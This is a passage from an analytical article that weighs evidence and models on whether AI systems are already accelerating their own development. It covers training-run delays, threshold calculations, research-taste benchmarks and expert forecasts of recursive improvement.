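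Chan's calculation has the same difficulty. When progress is ten times as fast, software quality doubles every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Quality would double six or seven times during a three-month run. Either most of the improvements would have to reach the agents in some other way, or runs would have to become much shorter.

Chan and colleagues report that there is no direct evidence of how much time-intensive processes could slow progress. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They name training runs as the most important time-intensive process. Companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding ways to reach a given ability with less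 training, but the authors don't know how much time either approach could save. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much long runs and experiments slow progress.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses the theoretical effect of such delays. He calls the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps build the generation time. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave it out by treating improvement as continuous. Suppose AI ability *A* starts at 2 and improves at a rate of *A*² per year. With continuous improvement, *A* reaches infinity after six months. If the improvement arrives only once a year, *A* is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. This growth is still extraordinarily fast, but *A* never reaches infinity.

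Ord proves that ability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

where *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th trip and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings. Larger improvements can't compensate for trips that are too slow. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on satisfy the first condition, and times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't. If no trip can be shorter than some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it never goes to infinity at a fixed date.

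Ord discusses an old example in which AI researchers run on computers that they make twice as fast in each generation. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, which implies infinitely many doublings within four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would take 45 months. Speed would then double four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, but the growth rate would stay constant. For growth to accelerate further, each generation would have to bring a larger gain than the last.

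The minimum time depends on the kind of improvement. Agents can rewrite the software around a model in hours or days, fine-tuning takes longer, and a new model takes months. Progress could therefore keep its pace during a long training run if the faster methods kept bringing gains. Davidson and Houlden think these methods may have strongly diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same. In that case, progress would speed up between training runs and then stall until the next one.

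### How close current AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

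They set the return to research to 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. They use natural logarithms, so the last quantity, about 6.5, is the number of points the index rises when training becomes *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each index point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

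They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, compounded. They assume no gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from early 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic reported getting four times as much done with AI. To meet the threshold over that period, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high and note that people's work is only one of several research inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point.

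Other uncertainties could put current AI above the threshold. The 9% gain per point is an average, and the gain has probably grown. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 17% per point. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the yearly tripling covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that covers all kinds of software improvement, which is tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below their estimate of the gain. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

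So the comparison of 9% with 15% is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun. Chan and colleagues take it to show that AI hasn't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. The public data are also consistent with AI having already passed the threshold or still being far from it.

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits further progress. If two necessary processes each account for half of the computation, making one of them infinitely efficient would only halve the total computation. This is Amdahl's law applied to the product of the research. An algorithm may also be close to its own limit, as when a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and can at most double its speed.

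### What better experimental taste adds

In Cunningham's calibration, more capable AI helps because each unit of computation spent on AI researchers does more work. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, in which better taste makes each hour of experiments more productive. Since December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 index points, equivalent to about 0.151 per point in the units of the threshold. The total gain in research effort per point is then

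0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + γ × (share of spending on AI researchers)

where γ is the improvement in an AI researcher's output per index point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. The table gives the value of γ needed to reach 0.154.

| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.21 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.27 |
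| 33% | 30% | 37% | 0.30 |
| 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.47 |

Without human researchers, progress would accelerate across most of the estimated range for γ, almost regardless of how a company divides its spending. If a third of spending still goes to people, acceleration requires a γ near the top of the range, and it becomes impossible once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Companies are probably in that position now. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, by one estimate, and 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, by another. Together, these estimates would put experiments at around 60% of the total.

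The calculation therefore concerns a future company in which AI directs all the experiments. It also assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on TasteVal's small tasks, and that γ doesn't already include any of the benefit of better taste. The 4.6-point figure has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. If the true figure is 8.8, a fully automated company that splits its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers would need a γ of 0.23 instead of 0.16.

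Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In that model, the speed of progress after AI takes over all coding depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. The model can produce what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last.

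| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose the original settings in August 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the new results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and the caution is justified. The original value of about 8 is within TasteVal's interval, so the benchmark doesn't clearly contradict it. The substitution also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing a problem, improve as fast as those it does, although the best model was barely better than chance at judging research proposals. The substitution mainly shows how much such forecasts depend on one number that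 forecasters had previously set by judgement.

### The pace so far

If AI were already speeding up its own development a lot, general measures of ability should show it. Jaffe and Sherburn's two trends allow a rough check against the Epoch index. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, or every 15.7 points on the index, so leading models gained about 13 points a year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, or every 4.6 points, which is about 18 points a year. On these figures, general ability has risen about 1.4 times as fast since December 2025 as before, while the multiplier has grown almost five times as fast. The uncertainty is wide enough that progress on the index may not have sped up at all.

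A larger acceleration appears in METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Research agents are unlikely to have started this acceleration, because in January 2025 AI still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved.

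Even a clear rise in the pace of progress wouldn't be enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading companies two- to threefold. Both would speed up research without any help from AI. Reports that agents write most of the code or lead a quarter of the work measure inputs to research, as does the 100-fold growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents. These figures don't measure how much sooner better models arrive.

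Forecasters were cautious before the recent surge in agent use. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These estimates are compatible because a system that can do all the work of building its successor may still have to wait months for the training run.

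Companies could more directly measure the effect of waiting. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to lower the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, and they ask companies to publish it.
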